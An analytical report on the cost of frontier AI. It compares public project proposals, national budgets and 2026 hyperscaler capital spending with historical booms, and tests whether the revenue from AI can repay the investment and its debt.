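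### A CERN for AI and other shared projects

A "CERN for AI" would be modelled on the European physics laboratory, where many countries share the cost of machines that none of them would buy alone. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, proposes an AI "telescope" of this kind. It would be the largest computing centre on Earth, with hundreds of permanent staff and thousands of participating university laboratories. He argues that universities should be able to study the most powerful systems, and that sharing clusters worth $10–100 million would give them at most a hundredth of the computing they need.

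Baldi expects the telescope to cost over $100 billion, and perhaps $1 trillion if it continues for one or two decades. A budget of $100 billion over ten years is $10 billion a year, about half of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. That would support a good system, though one behind the leaders. A budget of $1 trillion over the same period is $100 billion a year, which matches the projected yearly cost of OpenAI's programme for 2027 to 2030 and could pay for a leading system.

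Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would start with a pilot project, expand if that worked, absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. He estimates that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 would require 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment. That investment would buy a leading system. Starting gradually would let governments stop before spending most of the money.

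The Transmitter's essay *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models* proposes a much smaller project, an institute to study biological and artificial intelligence. It calls for at least $1 billion to launch the institute and perhaps $100 million for each major area, such as recording whole brains. It recommends private funding because a new American agency would face political obstacles and an international body could take decades to agree. A billion dollars would pay for excellent research equipment, or for a mouse emulation at Schons's price, but for only about ten days of OpenAI's research and development at the 2026 rate.

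| Project | Status | Sum | What it could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's Manhattan-style programme | Recommended, November 2024 | None named | A leading system, at $122–244 billion a year |
| Genesis Mission | Launched November 2025; no 2027 budget by late November 2026 | Over $5 billion from agencies, $2.5 billion from companies | Research grants and shared equipment |
| AI gigafactories | Tender opened July 2026 | €30 billion planned, €1 billion firm from the EU | Shared computing, or a trailing system |
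| Allied partnership | Academic proposal, September 2024 | Hundreds of billions of dollars | A leading system |
| AI telescope | Academic proposal, about 2024 | $100 billion to $1 trillion | A trailing system at the low end, a leading one at the high end |
| Intelligence institute | Essay, about 2025 | At least $1 billion | Research equipment |

The projects that could buy a leading system have no money, and those with money could not buy one.

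### What one country can afford

Few countries could pay for a leading AI system on their own. Woodward and Rogoyski put a 100,000-chip cluster at $3–5 billion and a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion, excluding the cost of experiments and researchers. They conclude that no state except the United States and China is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability.

Even a wealthy country can depend on foreign chips. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, but it still relies on American chips. It has a framework agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt campus, and it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

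Europe's higher electricity prices add relatively little to the cost of training a model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that European industry pays roughly twice as much for power as American industry. Since electricity makes up about 9 per cent of the cost of a training run, doubling its price adds about 9 per cent to the total.

Many governments could afford to train a model that lags behind the leading ones. Malagon and colleagues estimate that Brazil or Mexico could train one with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for $8–14 million on H100 chips. Their estimates for the two countries are almost the same, even though Brazil charges a 16 per cent import duty. Recalculating with their formula gives about $9–17 million. That covers the chips and power for one successful run, so a programme with experiments and staff could easily cost ten times as much.

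Many governments could spend even less by adapting a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this would cost a few million dollars per model, and that domestic computing capacity to run such models for government would cost tens to low hundreds of millions.

### Arguments for public funding, and the replies

The strongest recent argument for public funding is that countries relying on foreign models can lose access to them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. The company could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Foreign customers regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite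 navigation, where American control of GPS led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

A European data centre full of American chips would still depend partly on the United States, which could restrict the supply of new chips. The gigafactory tender also allows large American cloud companies to be major customers. If the goal is to keep essential services running, a government can store a copy of an open model and buy the machines to run it. That costs perhaps a hundredth as much as a frontier data centre, though the country would have to accept an older or weaker system.

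Security is another argument for a joint project. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A joint project could train its models in better-protected buildings. Governments could also require companies to meet the same standard. Belfield recommends this too, and it would cost taxpayers much less.

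Public projects also tend to move slowly. By 22 October, three weeks before the original deadline, the gigafactory tender had received no bids, and Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that the European Commission extended it to 3 December. Bidders often wait until the last moment, so the lack of bids is weak evidence about their interest. But the timetable is long anyway, with two years between the tender and the opening of the sites, whereas the private company xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months. In those two years, the same budget would come to buy about 1.7 times as much computing, while the largest company runs would grow 25-fold if the present trend continues.

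Pay is a problem mainly for small projects. Employing two thousand researchers at $1 million each would cost $2 billion a year, which is less than 1 per cent of a $244 billion budget but more than four times the Senate's draft for Genesis. A large project could afford them if it were legally allowed to pay such salaries, but it would still have to persuade them to leave companies that also offer shares.

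A public project may also pay for work that companies are already doing. Berg and Ho projected that American buyers would spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware without a national project. Another $244 billion would roughly double demand, so part of the money would go on higher prices. Chessen and Martell suggest avoiding some of this duplication by funding technical approaches that companies neglect. That would cost far less than another frontier programme and be particularly useful if LeCun is right that language models lack something essential.

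Chessen and Martell also warn that a secret, military project could start a race that the United States might lose. China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and they report that it adds generating capacity five times as fast as the United States. If China answered a $732 billion project with one of the same size, the two countries together would spend about $1.5 trillion, possibly without either gaining a lead. Chessen and Martell would prefer an open, civilian programme, while Belfield would seek agreements with adversaries once the allied project had absorbed its competitors. Under his plan, no such agreement would be in place during the riskiest period, while the project is growing.

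## Comparing with corporate budgets and private building booms

Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, nearly as much as the $244 billion a year that Berg and Ho imagined for a national AI project. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are the largest hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres. People often quote their combined capital expenditure as the cost of the AI boom. Only part of that spending goes to general AI, so any comparison with other budgets depends on how large that part is.

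### The totals for 2026

The four companies spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's total of their published figures in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). In all of 2024 they spent about $250 billion. Their October forecasts for 2026 add up to $720–740 billion. EconoTimes also lists these forecasts in *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026).

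| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | January forecast for 2026 | October forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | Over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

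Other published totals can differ because of when the forecasts were made or which companies are counted. The $650 billion that TechRadar quotes from the investment firm Bridgewater covers the same four companies but is close to their January forecasts. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the market research firm TrendForce forecasts a higher total, $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. TrendForce also counts Oracle and four Chinese companies, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. If TrendForce uses the first four companies' own forecasts, its total leaves about $220–240 billion for the other five in 2026.

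Leases cause smaller differences. Accountants count a finance lease, a long rental that resembles a purchase, as capital expenditure, but not an operating lease, which is more like ordinary rent. Microsoft's $45.2 billion includes $7.4 billion of finance leases, because the company records the full value of each lease on the day it starts. The *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports that Microsoft paid $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment. Meta instead counts its lease repayments, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026) gives $75.9 billion for Amazon, while Fitzgerald's higher figure includes finance leases. Using the lower figures for Amazon and Microsoft reduces the quarter's total to about $202 billion.

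Accounting changes can also look like changes in investment. In July, Microsoft (2026) extended the assumed life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years. As a result, more of its future leases will count as operating leases, so it adjusted its 2026 forecast to about $175 billion even though its investment plans had not changed. Meta's capital expenditure leaves out about $33 billion that other investors are expected to contribute to AI data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas. Meta owns a fifth of these projects, which have an expected total cost of $41 billion, and will rent the finished buildings.

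These differences hardly affect a comparison with another industry or with GDP, but they matter more for growth rates, because Microsoft's reclassified leases would make its spending appear to slow.

### Counting the same money once

A much larger error comes from adding a chip maker's sales to its customers' purchases. At the prices used earlier, a chip maker sells one chip for $30,000. A server manufacturer installs it and charges $49,200 for the chip's share of the server. A cloud company pays $60,500 for the installed chip and its share of the network, and counts this as capital expenditure. The cloud company then rents the chip to an AI developer for $2 an hour, or about $70,000 over four years. Adding all four sums gives about $210,000 for equipment that cost the cloud company $60,500.

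Spending is best counted when the cloud company buys the equipment, because that purchase includes the chip, the server and the network. The $720–740 billion therefore already includes Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers, and much of OpenAI's $50 billion computing bill for 2026 pays for the use of the same machines. TechRadar also mentions forecasts of $2.5 trillion in AI spending in 2026, more than three times the four companies' total. That figure probably counts some hardware more than once, and may also include software and services.

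Rented capacity can cause double counting even within capital expenditure. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* that Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion in capital expenditure for the third quarter but fell short because outside suppliers delivered some capacity late. If Microsoft records a finance lease on a supplier's chips and the supplier records buying them, a total for both companies counts those chips twice.

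Google creates the opposite problem because it sells its own AI chips to other companies. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, increased its inventory from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. Google told investors that part of the increase was for chip sales. Unsold chips count as inventory, so they enter an industry's capital expenditure only when a buyer records them. Amazon intends to start selling its chips outside its own cloud by the end of 2027, which will make this spending harder to track.

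### How much of it pays for general AI

The companies do not publish how much they spend on general AI, and even the AI share of their spending is unclear. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65 per cent, of the company's third-quarter spending. The rest went to its other businesses. Amazon's forecast for the year includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

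At Microsoft, about three quarters of capital expenditure went to short-lived assets, mainly processors, some of which run ordinary software. A year earlier the share was about half, and Directions on Microsoft (2025) listed the uses of that half as meeting customer demand, running Microsoft's own applications, research, and replacing old servers.

One way to estimate AI spending is to subtract what the companies spent before the boom. Amazon (2026) reports that its net purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion in the year to September, and attributes the increase primarily to AI. Together, the four companies spent roughly $150 billion in 2023 and $250 billion in 2024, which is a reasonable range for their ordinary spending. Subtracting those sums from $730 billion, the middle of their forecasts for 2026, leaves $480–580 billion for AI.

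Both baselines are imperfect. Spending in 2024 already included a lot of AI, but since then ordinary cloud services have grown and memory chips have become more expensive. Amazon also spent nearly $28 billion outside AWS in a single quarter, which makes the higher baseline more plausible.

By the Epoch AI estimates used earlier, the five leading American companies trying to build the most capable AI systems had 35 to 52 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, about 3.5 times OpenAI's 10 to 15 per cent. The rest does work such as choosing advertisements, recommending videos and running other companies' models. If the machines bought in 2026 are split among users in the same way, the five developers' share is worth about $170–300 billion.

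If all five split their computing evenly between research and serving customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, $85–150 billion would go to research and training. At a tenth of that amount, final training runs would cost about $8–15 billion.

| What to include | 2026 spending | Share of the $730 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All capital expenditure by the four companies | $720–740 billion | 100% |
| AI | $480–580 billion | 65–80% |
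| AI used by the five leading developers | $170–300 billion | 23–41% |
| Their research and training | $85–150 billion | 12–21% |
| Their final training runs | $8–15 billion | 1–2% |

The research and training row is the best estimate of what the boom spends on general AI, because it includes experiments but excludes serving customers. It counts only hardware, so salaries would be extra. OpenAI's budget gives a partial check. Half of its $50 billion for computing is $25 billion, and 3.5 times that is $88 billion, near the bottom of the range. The check uses the same ratios as the estimate, so it tests only the prices. One would expect a result near the bottom, because a growing company pays for one year's use of its machines, while their owner pays for several years of use in advance.

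The weakest assumption is that computing is split evenly between research and serving customers. Microsoft describes its machines as a "fungible fleet", meaning it can move them from one use to another, so a chip bought to train models may be used mostly to answer customers' questions. If only a third of the five developers' computing went to research, the estimate would fall to $55–100 billion.

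The estimate also treats all research at these developers as work towards general AI, but the companies' stated aims vary. Meta (2026) says it wants to deliver "personal superintelligence for everyone". Fitzgerald counted mentions of superintelligence in the companies' discussions with investors and found none at Amazon or Google. This is weak evidence about Google's aims, because its DeepMind laboratory has long pursued general AI. Microsoft has a more modest goal for its own models: to match the leading ones within three to six months at a fraction of the training cost. Much of what Amazon and Microsoft build therefore supports other companies' attempts.

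### Research budgets and oil wells

Research budgets need a separate comparison from capital expenditure, because they include salaries and only the yearly cost of using equipment.

OpenAI's research and development will cost about $35 billion in 2026. Volkswagen, which has one of the largest research budgets outside the technology industry, spent about $23 billion in 2024, and the drug company Johnson & Johnson spent about $17 billion. Volkswagen and Johnson & Johnson divided their money among many vehicles or medicines, while OpenAI's research is more concentrated because its several products share the same underlying models.

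| Yearly spending | Approximate sum | Type of spending |
|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation, 2024 | $9 billion | Research budget |
| Johnson & Johnson, 2024 | $17 billion | Research and development |
| Volkswagen, 2024 | $23 billion | Research and development |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $35 billion | Research and development |
| US National Institutes of Health, 2024 | $47 billion | Research budget |
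| Five AI developers' research and training, 2026 | $85–150 billion | Share of capital expenditure |
| All US government research and development, 2024 | $200 billion | Research budget |
| Finding and producing oil and gas worldwide, 2025 | $570 billion | Capital expenditure |
| Four hyperscalers, 2026 | $720–740 billion | Capital expenditure |

OpenAI now spends about four times as much on research as the National Science Foundation, which funds American university research in most fields outside medicine. OpenAI still spends less than the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. If its programme grows to about $100 billion a year between 2027 and 2030, as its commitments imply, it will cost half as much as all US government-funded research, including military research.

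The oil and gas industry is a better match for the hyperscalers, because it also makes large investments years before they pay off. The four companies will spend more in 2026 than all the world's oil and gas companies spent on finding and producing fuel in 2025, though including spending on pipelines and refineries would narrow the gap. Saudi Aramco, the largest oil producer, invests about $50 billion a year, less than a quarter of Amazon's total. The part of the hyperscalers' spending that goes to general AI research is roughly 15 to 26 per cent of the oil industry's spending.

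Both industries have to keep investing just to maintain what they have. Oil wells produce less each year, and computing equipment ages quickly. Google told investors that about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The other 35 per cent went on data centres, which it expects to last seven to 40 years.

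### Railways, telephones and the Moon

The four companies' capital expenditure equals about 2.3 per cent of American GDP in 2026, which will be about $32 trillion. That is nearly six times Apollo's share at its peak, and nearly three times the share that all of NASA took. The estimated $85–150 billion for general AI research is 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of GDP, close to Apollo's peak share. Relative to GDP, AI spending is therefore much larger than Apollo's only if it includes the data centres that serve customers.

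The four companies build in many countries and buy imported equipment, so the 2.3 per cent shows how large their spending is relative to American GDP, not how much it adds to the American economy. TrendForce's $957 billion would be a poor figure to compare with American GDP because it includes Chinese companies. If the four companies' spending reaches $1 trillion in 2027, which Fitzgerald thinks likely, it will equal about 3 per cent of GDP.

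Private investors have paid for larger booms than this, at least as a share of the economy. British railway companies spent about £44 million on construction in 1847, at the height of the railway mania. If British GDP was £600 million, that was about 7 per cent of it.

Nobody measured GDP in 1847, so economic historians have reconstructed it from incomplete records of taxes, wages, trade and production. If the true figure was within 20 per cent of £600 million, the railways' share was between 6 and 9 per cent. American figures are less certain because both GDP and railway spending are in doubt, as promoters often exaggerated construction costs to enrich themselves. Estimates for the peak years of the 1870s and 1880s run from about 2 to 6 per cent of GDP, so it is unclear whether the hyperscalers have caught up with American railways.

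The telecommunications boom is better documented. American companies invested about $120 billion in telephone, cable and data networks in 2000, or 1.2 per cent of GDP. The hyperscalers' investment in 2026 is about twice as large a share of GDP.

| Spending | Peak or latest year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1847 | 6–9% |
| American railways | 1870s and 1880s | 2–6% |
| American telecommunications | 2000 | 1.2% |
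| Apollo | 1966 | 0.4% |
| Four hyperscalers | 2026 | 2.3% |
| General AI research and training | 2026 | 0.3–0.5% |

A single year's share does not show how long the investment lasts. Railway lines and buried cables remained useful for decades, including many whose builders went bankrupt. If AI spending stopped, most of the servers would be obsolete within about six years, leaving only the buildings and power connections. A dollar of AI capital expenditure in 2026 therefore adds less to a country's lasting infrastructure than a dollar spent on railway track.

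Executives are aware of the railway comparison. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told analysts in July that people in the industry were reading a book about 1873, when overextended railway finance collapsed and set off a long depression. He expected ups and downs but said the long-term shift to AI was clear.

### Company money instead of public money

Hyperscalers now have enough income to fund a project as large as Baldi's $100 billion AI telescope on their own. Amazon's operations brought in $168 billion in cash in the year to September 2026, more than the $122 billion that would match Apollo's peak share of the economy.

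Even so, that income no longer covers everything they are building. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus what it spends on property and equipment. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Amazon's was negative $42.4 billion over the year. In the third quarter, Alphabet's was negative $9.1 billion and Meta's was negative $2.1 billion, while Microsoft's was positive $18.6 billion.

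Alphabet's capital expenditure that quarter was 121 per cent of the cash from its operations. It borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes, raised $12.4 billion by selling new shares, and bought back no shares. Further growth therefore depends on outside lenders and investors, who will not fund it indefinitely. TechRadar cites a Financial Times report that banks are trying to pass on the risk of data centre debt as they approach their lending limits. Amazon's shares fell 7 per cent after its third-quarter results, partly because investors worried about how much cash it was using.

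A government programme is limited instead by the money Congress approves, and Congress can refuse, as both chambers did with the White House's request for the Genesis Mission. But a government can keep paying for a project that earns nothing, as the United States did with Apollo. Companies have to justify their spending by the sales they expect from it, and the next section covers whether those sales could be large enough.

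Companies may also be able to stop more quickly. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told analysts that processors make up most of the cost and have fairly short delivery times, so the company could slow its purchases if demand fell. It could also delay new buildings. Alphabet could not cut back as easily as Hood's answer suggests Microsoft could. At the end of September it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026, and another $152 billion committed to leases that had not started and other obligations. Not all of this is for AI, and the payments are spread over several years.

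Private funding also changes who decides what to build. Legislators could examine and vote on the budget of a public general AI project, but the hyperscalers do not have to reveal how much of their computing goes to general AI. Even their shareholders may have little say. Meta, for example, plans to create a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to pay for future investment.

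## Testing whether the spending can repay investors

The four largest hyperscalers will spend about $730 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. A rough estimate of the sales needed to repay that spending depends on what the assets cost, how long they last, the return investors want, and the share of sales left after running costs.

### The required-revenue calculation

Required revenue is the yearly sales needed for an investment to recover its cost and earn a stated return. The calculation works like a mortgage, with equal yearly payments that cover both the sum borrowed and the interest:

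yearly payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

required revenue = yearly payment ÷ margin

Here r is the annual return and n is the number of years the assets last. If $730 billion of assets last five years and investors want 10 per cent a year, the annual payment is $193 billion. Recovering the cost alone would take $146 billion a year, and the other $47 billion is the return on money not yet repaid. If electricity, staff and other running costs take half of sales, the margin is 50 per cent and the owners need $385 billion in sales a year for five years.

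The margin in this formula must be measured before subtracting the cost of the assets. Most published profit margins subtract depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment wearing out, so using one here would count the cost of the chips twice. Third-quarter figures in 中金在线's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (2026) imply operating margins of 39 per cent at Amazon's AWS and 36 per cent at Google Cloud. Both are after depreciation, so 50 per cent before depreciation is a reasonable assumption for a cloud company. An AI developer with a large research budget would have a lower margin.

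| Life of the assets | 40% margin | 50% margin | 60% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $734 billion | $587 billion | $489 billion |
| Four years | $576 billion | $461 billion | $384 billion |
| Five years | $481 billion | $385 billion | $321 billion |
| Six years | $419 billion | $335 billion | $279 billion |

The required return affects the sales needed less than the life of the assets does. With a five-year life and a 50 per cent margin, a 7 per cent return needs $356 billion in sales and a 15 per cent return needs $436 billion. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) assumes a 15 per cent return and a four-year life, which together raise the requirement to $511 billion. If the assets stand idle for a year before earning anything, the $385 billion requirement rises to $424 billion.

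Only part of the $730 billion pays for AI, so a test of AI revenue should leave out the rest. With a five-year life, a 10 per cent return and a 50 per cent margin, the earlier estimates of that part give:

| What the sales must repay | Cost in 2026 | Yearly sales needed |
|---|---|---|
| All capital expenditure by the four companies | $730 billion | $385 billion |
| AI | $480–580 billion | $253–306 billion |
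| AI used by the five leading developers | $170–300 billion | $90–158 billion |

These sums would cover only one year's purchases. If the four companies spent $730 billion every year, by the fifth year they would own five sets of assets, each needing $385 billion in yearly sales, for a total of $1.9 trillion. Comparing one year's purchases with all of today's AI revenue therefore makes the investment look easier to repay than it is.

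### What customers pay now

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's sales at about $81 billion a year at the end of October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI's at about $50 billion a year at the end of November. Both figures are run rates, which scale up recent sales to a full year. Together they come to about $131 billion, a third of the $385 billion and about half of what the AI part of the spending needs.

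A run rate assumes recent sales will continue, but the two companies' recent growth has been uneven. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50 per cent in that quarter. GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) attributes the growth to business customers, whose spending doubled. OpenAI's run rate then stayed flat for two months, and EconoTimes puts quarterly performance nearly 20 per cent below the company's projections. Anthropic's run rate jumped in a single month, but the company warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*.

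The cloud companies' sales are another measure. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure took in $110 billion in the third quarter, 56 per cent more than a year earlier. At an annual rate, the increase is about $157 billion, more than half of what one year's AI spending requires. Some of the increase came from ordinary computing and Google's chip sales. It also includes payments from OpenAI and Anthropic, so adding the cloud companies' sales to the developers' would count some money twice.

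Companies also earn money from AI that they don't report as AI revenue. Meta found that advertisers who took its AI assistant's advice got nearly 5 per cent more sales or other responses than similar advertisers who didn't, at the same cost per response, and spent 9 per cent more on advertising. These are Meta's own measurements, and advertisers who take the advice may differ from those who ignore it. Still, a test that counts only chatbot subscriptions and cloud bills will miss some of the return.

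Growth could close much of the gap. Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, which would raise its annual sales from $184 billion to about $360 billion. The three cloud companies also have some $1.8 trillion in signed contracts that they have yet to fulfil, according to 中金在线. But much of that backlog may consist of the roughly $1.65 trillion in commitments that OpenAI and Anthropic have made, nearly all for computing, and the safety of those contracts depends on the two developers' future income.

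### Earlier versions of the doubt

While OpenAI's revenue was still tiny, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital asked where the revenue to repay AI spending would come from, first in 2023 and again in June 2024 with a larger figure. Its *AI's $600B Question* doubled a forecast of Nvidia's yearly sales, because chips make up half the cost of owning a data centre, and then doubled the result so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50 per cent gross margin. The answer of $600 billion implies a forecast of about $150 billion a year for Nvidia.

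Sequoia Capital compared that with a generous guess at AI revenue: $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, and $5 billion each for six other companies. The total was $70 billion, which left a gap of about $500 billion. OpenAI's actual revenue was $3.4 billion a year.

The formula doesn't include an asset life or a required return. It tests whether one year's purchases will eventually bring in twice what they cost, so $730 billion of assets would have to bring in about $1.5 trillion over their life. The mortgage method requires $1.9 trillion over five years, mainly because it includes a return for investors.

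In July 2024, Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs put the coming investment in AI at more than $1 trillion and asked what trillion-dollar problem it would solve (quoted in Willison, 2024). He objected that earlier technologies had replaced expensive methods with cheap ones, while AI would replace low-wage jobs with something very costly.

JPMorgan estimated in November 2025 that earning a 10 per cent return on AI investment would take $650 billion in revenue a year. J.P. Morgan Asset Management equates this to $35 a month from every iPhone user. OODA Loop's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend* says the estimate covers investment expected through 2030. InvestmentNews' *AI’s $5T data-center boom will dip into every debt market, JPMorgan says* (2025) puts that investment at $5 trillion. If both are right, the estimate looks low. A 10 per cent return on $5 trillion is $500 billion a year, which would leave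 only $150 billion for running costs and replacing worn-out chips. At a 50 per cent margin, $650 billion in annual sales would repay about $1.2 trillion of assets that last five years, with a 10 per cent return.

Bain's *How Can We Meet AI’s Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) reached a much higher figure. Bain expected the world to need $500 billion of new data centres a year by 2030. It calculated that cloud companies can sustain capital expenditure of about a quarter of their revenue, so the industry would need $2 trillion in yearly sales. Bain estimated that even if companies moved all their in-house computing budgets to the cloud and spent everything they saved by using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research, the total would fall $800 billion short.

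Bain's ratio requires more sales for the same spending than the mortgage method does. Under the mortgage method, spending $500 billion every year on five-year assets would require $1.3 trillion in sales at a 50 per cent margin, and would require Bain's $2 trillion only if the margin were 33 per cent. The four hyperscalers have passed Bain's level of spending four years early. At Bain's ratio, spending $730 billion a year would require $2.9 trillion in sales.

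Revenue has grown much faster than the doubters assumed. OpenAI's revenue has risen about fifteenfold since June 2024, while capital expenditure at the five companies in Wachter and Wachter's data (the four hyperscalers and Oracle) has slightly more than tripled since that year. In 2024, OpenAI's $3.4 billion in revenue was about 3 per cent of the sales needed to repay those companies' spending for the year. OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in about a third of the sales needed to repay the spending for 2026. But the gap between revenue and the sales needed has more than doubled in dollars, from about $115 billion to nearly $270 billion.

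Two revenue figures for 2030 indicate what it would take to meet JPMorgan's target. OpenAI was aiming for $200 billion that year, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management, and PitchBook (2026) calculates that Anthropic needs $345–450 billion to justify a $965 billion valuation, for a combined $545–650 billion. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 50 to 60 per cent a year from its October run rate to reach PitchBook's range.

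### How long a chip earns money

Google expects its servers to last six years, Wachter and Wachter assume four, and Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* notes that faster chips displace current ones every two or three years. These can all be true, because a chip may keep working long after it stops being the cheapest way to do a job.

A company can report higher profits by assuming that its equipment will last longer, but this brings in no money and doesn't change what the company paid. If 65 per cent of the $730 billion goes on servers and network equipment, as at Google, spreading that cost evenly over six years gives a yearly charge of $79 billion. Spreading it over three years gives a yearly charge of $158 billion.

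Investors' returns depend on how quickly the chips' earnings fall. The table of required sales assumed equal income every year, but customers pay less for an old chip once a better one is available. Suppose the assets run for six years while their income falls by 28 per cent a year, the rate at which Cottier and colleagues assume hardware loses value. To earn a 10 per cent return, the owners would need about $600 billion of sales in the first year, falling to less than $120 billion in the sixth. The first-year figure is roughly what they would need each year if the assets earned a steady income for only three years.

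Buildings last longer, which reduces the revenue required. If servers last six years and the remaining 35 per cent of the spending goes on buildings and power connections that last 20, required revenue falls from $385 billion to $278 billion. If servers last three years, it is $442 billion. The five-year assumption gives the same result as servers that last a little over three and a half years, so it is a moderate one.

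For now, a shortage of computing power keeps old chips valuable. Microsoft told investors that demand still exceeded what it could supply, and Google began renting other companies' machines near the end of the third quarter. The assumption that chips last six years won't be properly tested until supply catches up. Sequoia Capital predicted in 2024 that better chips would make buyers regret what they paid for the H100. Its later essay, *AI in 2026*, warns that hyperscalers' purchases could be outdated by the time general AI arrives, though it expects customers to keep adopting AI in the meantime.

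### Falling cash flow and borrowed money

In the third quarter of 2026, the four hyperscalers generated $175.5 billion in cash from operations and paid $200.5 billion for property and equipment. Their combined free cash flow was negative $25 billion, down from $8 billion in the previous quarter. Cash from operations grew 10 per cent from a year earlier, while cash payments for property and equipment more than doubled.

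A company pays for a chip at once and earns the money back over years, so negative free cash flow does not show that the investment has failed. A better test is whether cash from operations is rising fast enough to repay earlier purchases. The four companies' combined cash from operations rose at a rate of about $66 billion a year. Repaying the roughly $360 billion they spent in 2025 requires $95 billion a year by the mortgage formula. The increase covers about 70 per cent of that, and some of the increase would have come without AI. However, a European fine and a large purchase of chips for resale reduced Google's cash flow, and some of the data centres paid for in 2025 have yet to earn a full year's income.

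Companies have borrowed to fill the gap. J.P. Morgan Asset Management reports that the four hyperscalers and Oracle issued $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026. Lenders usually charge technology companies less than the average for borrowers with strong credit ratings, but now charge them more. Investors offered to buy about four times the bonds on sale in the first half of 2026, but only 1.4 times in the first deal of the second half.

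Much of the debt is harder to see because developers and investment funds borrow the money, build the data centres and lease them out. Chicago Booth estimates that there is about $520 billion in hyperscaler bonds, $250 billion in loans for particular data centres, and roughly $300 billion in private loans, asset-backed bonds and loans with chips as collateral. Hyperscalers have also signed about $675 billion of leases that have not yet started.

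Borrowing changes who loses money if a data centre's sales never come, but it does little to reduce the sales the centre needs. According to Fortune (2026), lenders are covering more than 85 per cent of construction costs on average. Suppose a $1 billion data centre has an $850 million loan and $650 million of the total went on equipment. If the equipment loses 28 per cent of its value in a year and the building keeps its value, the whole centre is worth $818 million. The owner's $150 million is gone on paper, and selling everything would leave the lender $32 million short. The loan remains safe as long as the tenant keeps paying the rent.

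Chip suppliers have begun to take on some of their customers' financial risk. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a $6.3 billion deal to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave, a company that rents out its chips, could not sell before early 2032. In June 2026 two investment firms set up a company to borrow $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for less than the debt, Broadcom, which makes the chips, will cover the senior lenders' shortfall.

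This kind of guarantee is weakest when lenders most need it. If several developers stopped paying their leases, used chips would flood the market just as Broadcom's sales fell. Chicago Booth estimates that a severe loss of confidence would cut the value of AI-linked shares by $10–14 trillion but cause only $60–140 billion of loan losses. The first loan losses would fall mainly on private lending funds, and through them on pension plans and endowments. Banks are better protected than they were in 2008.

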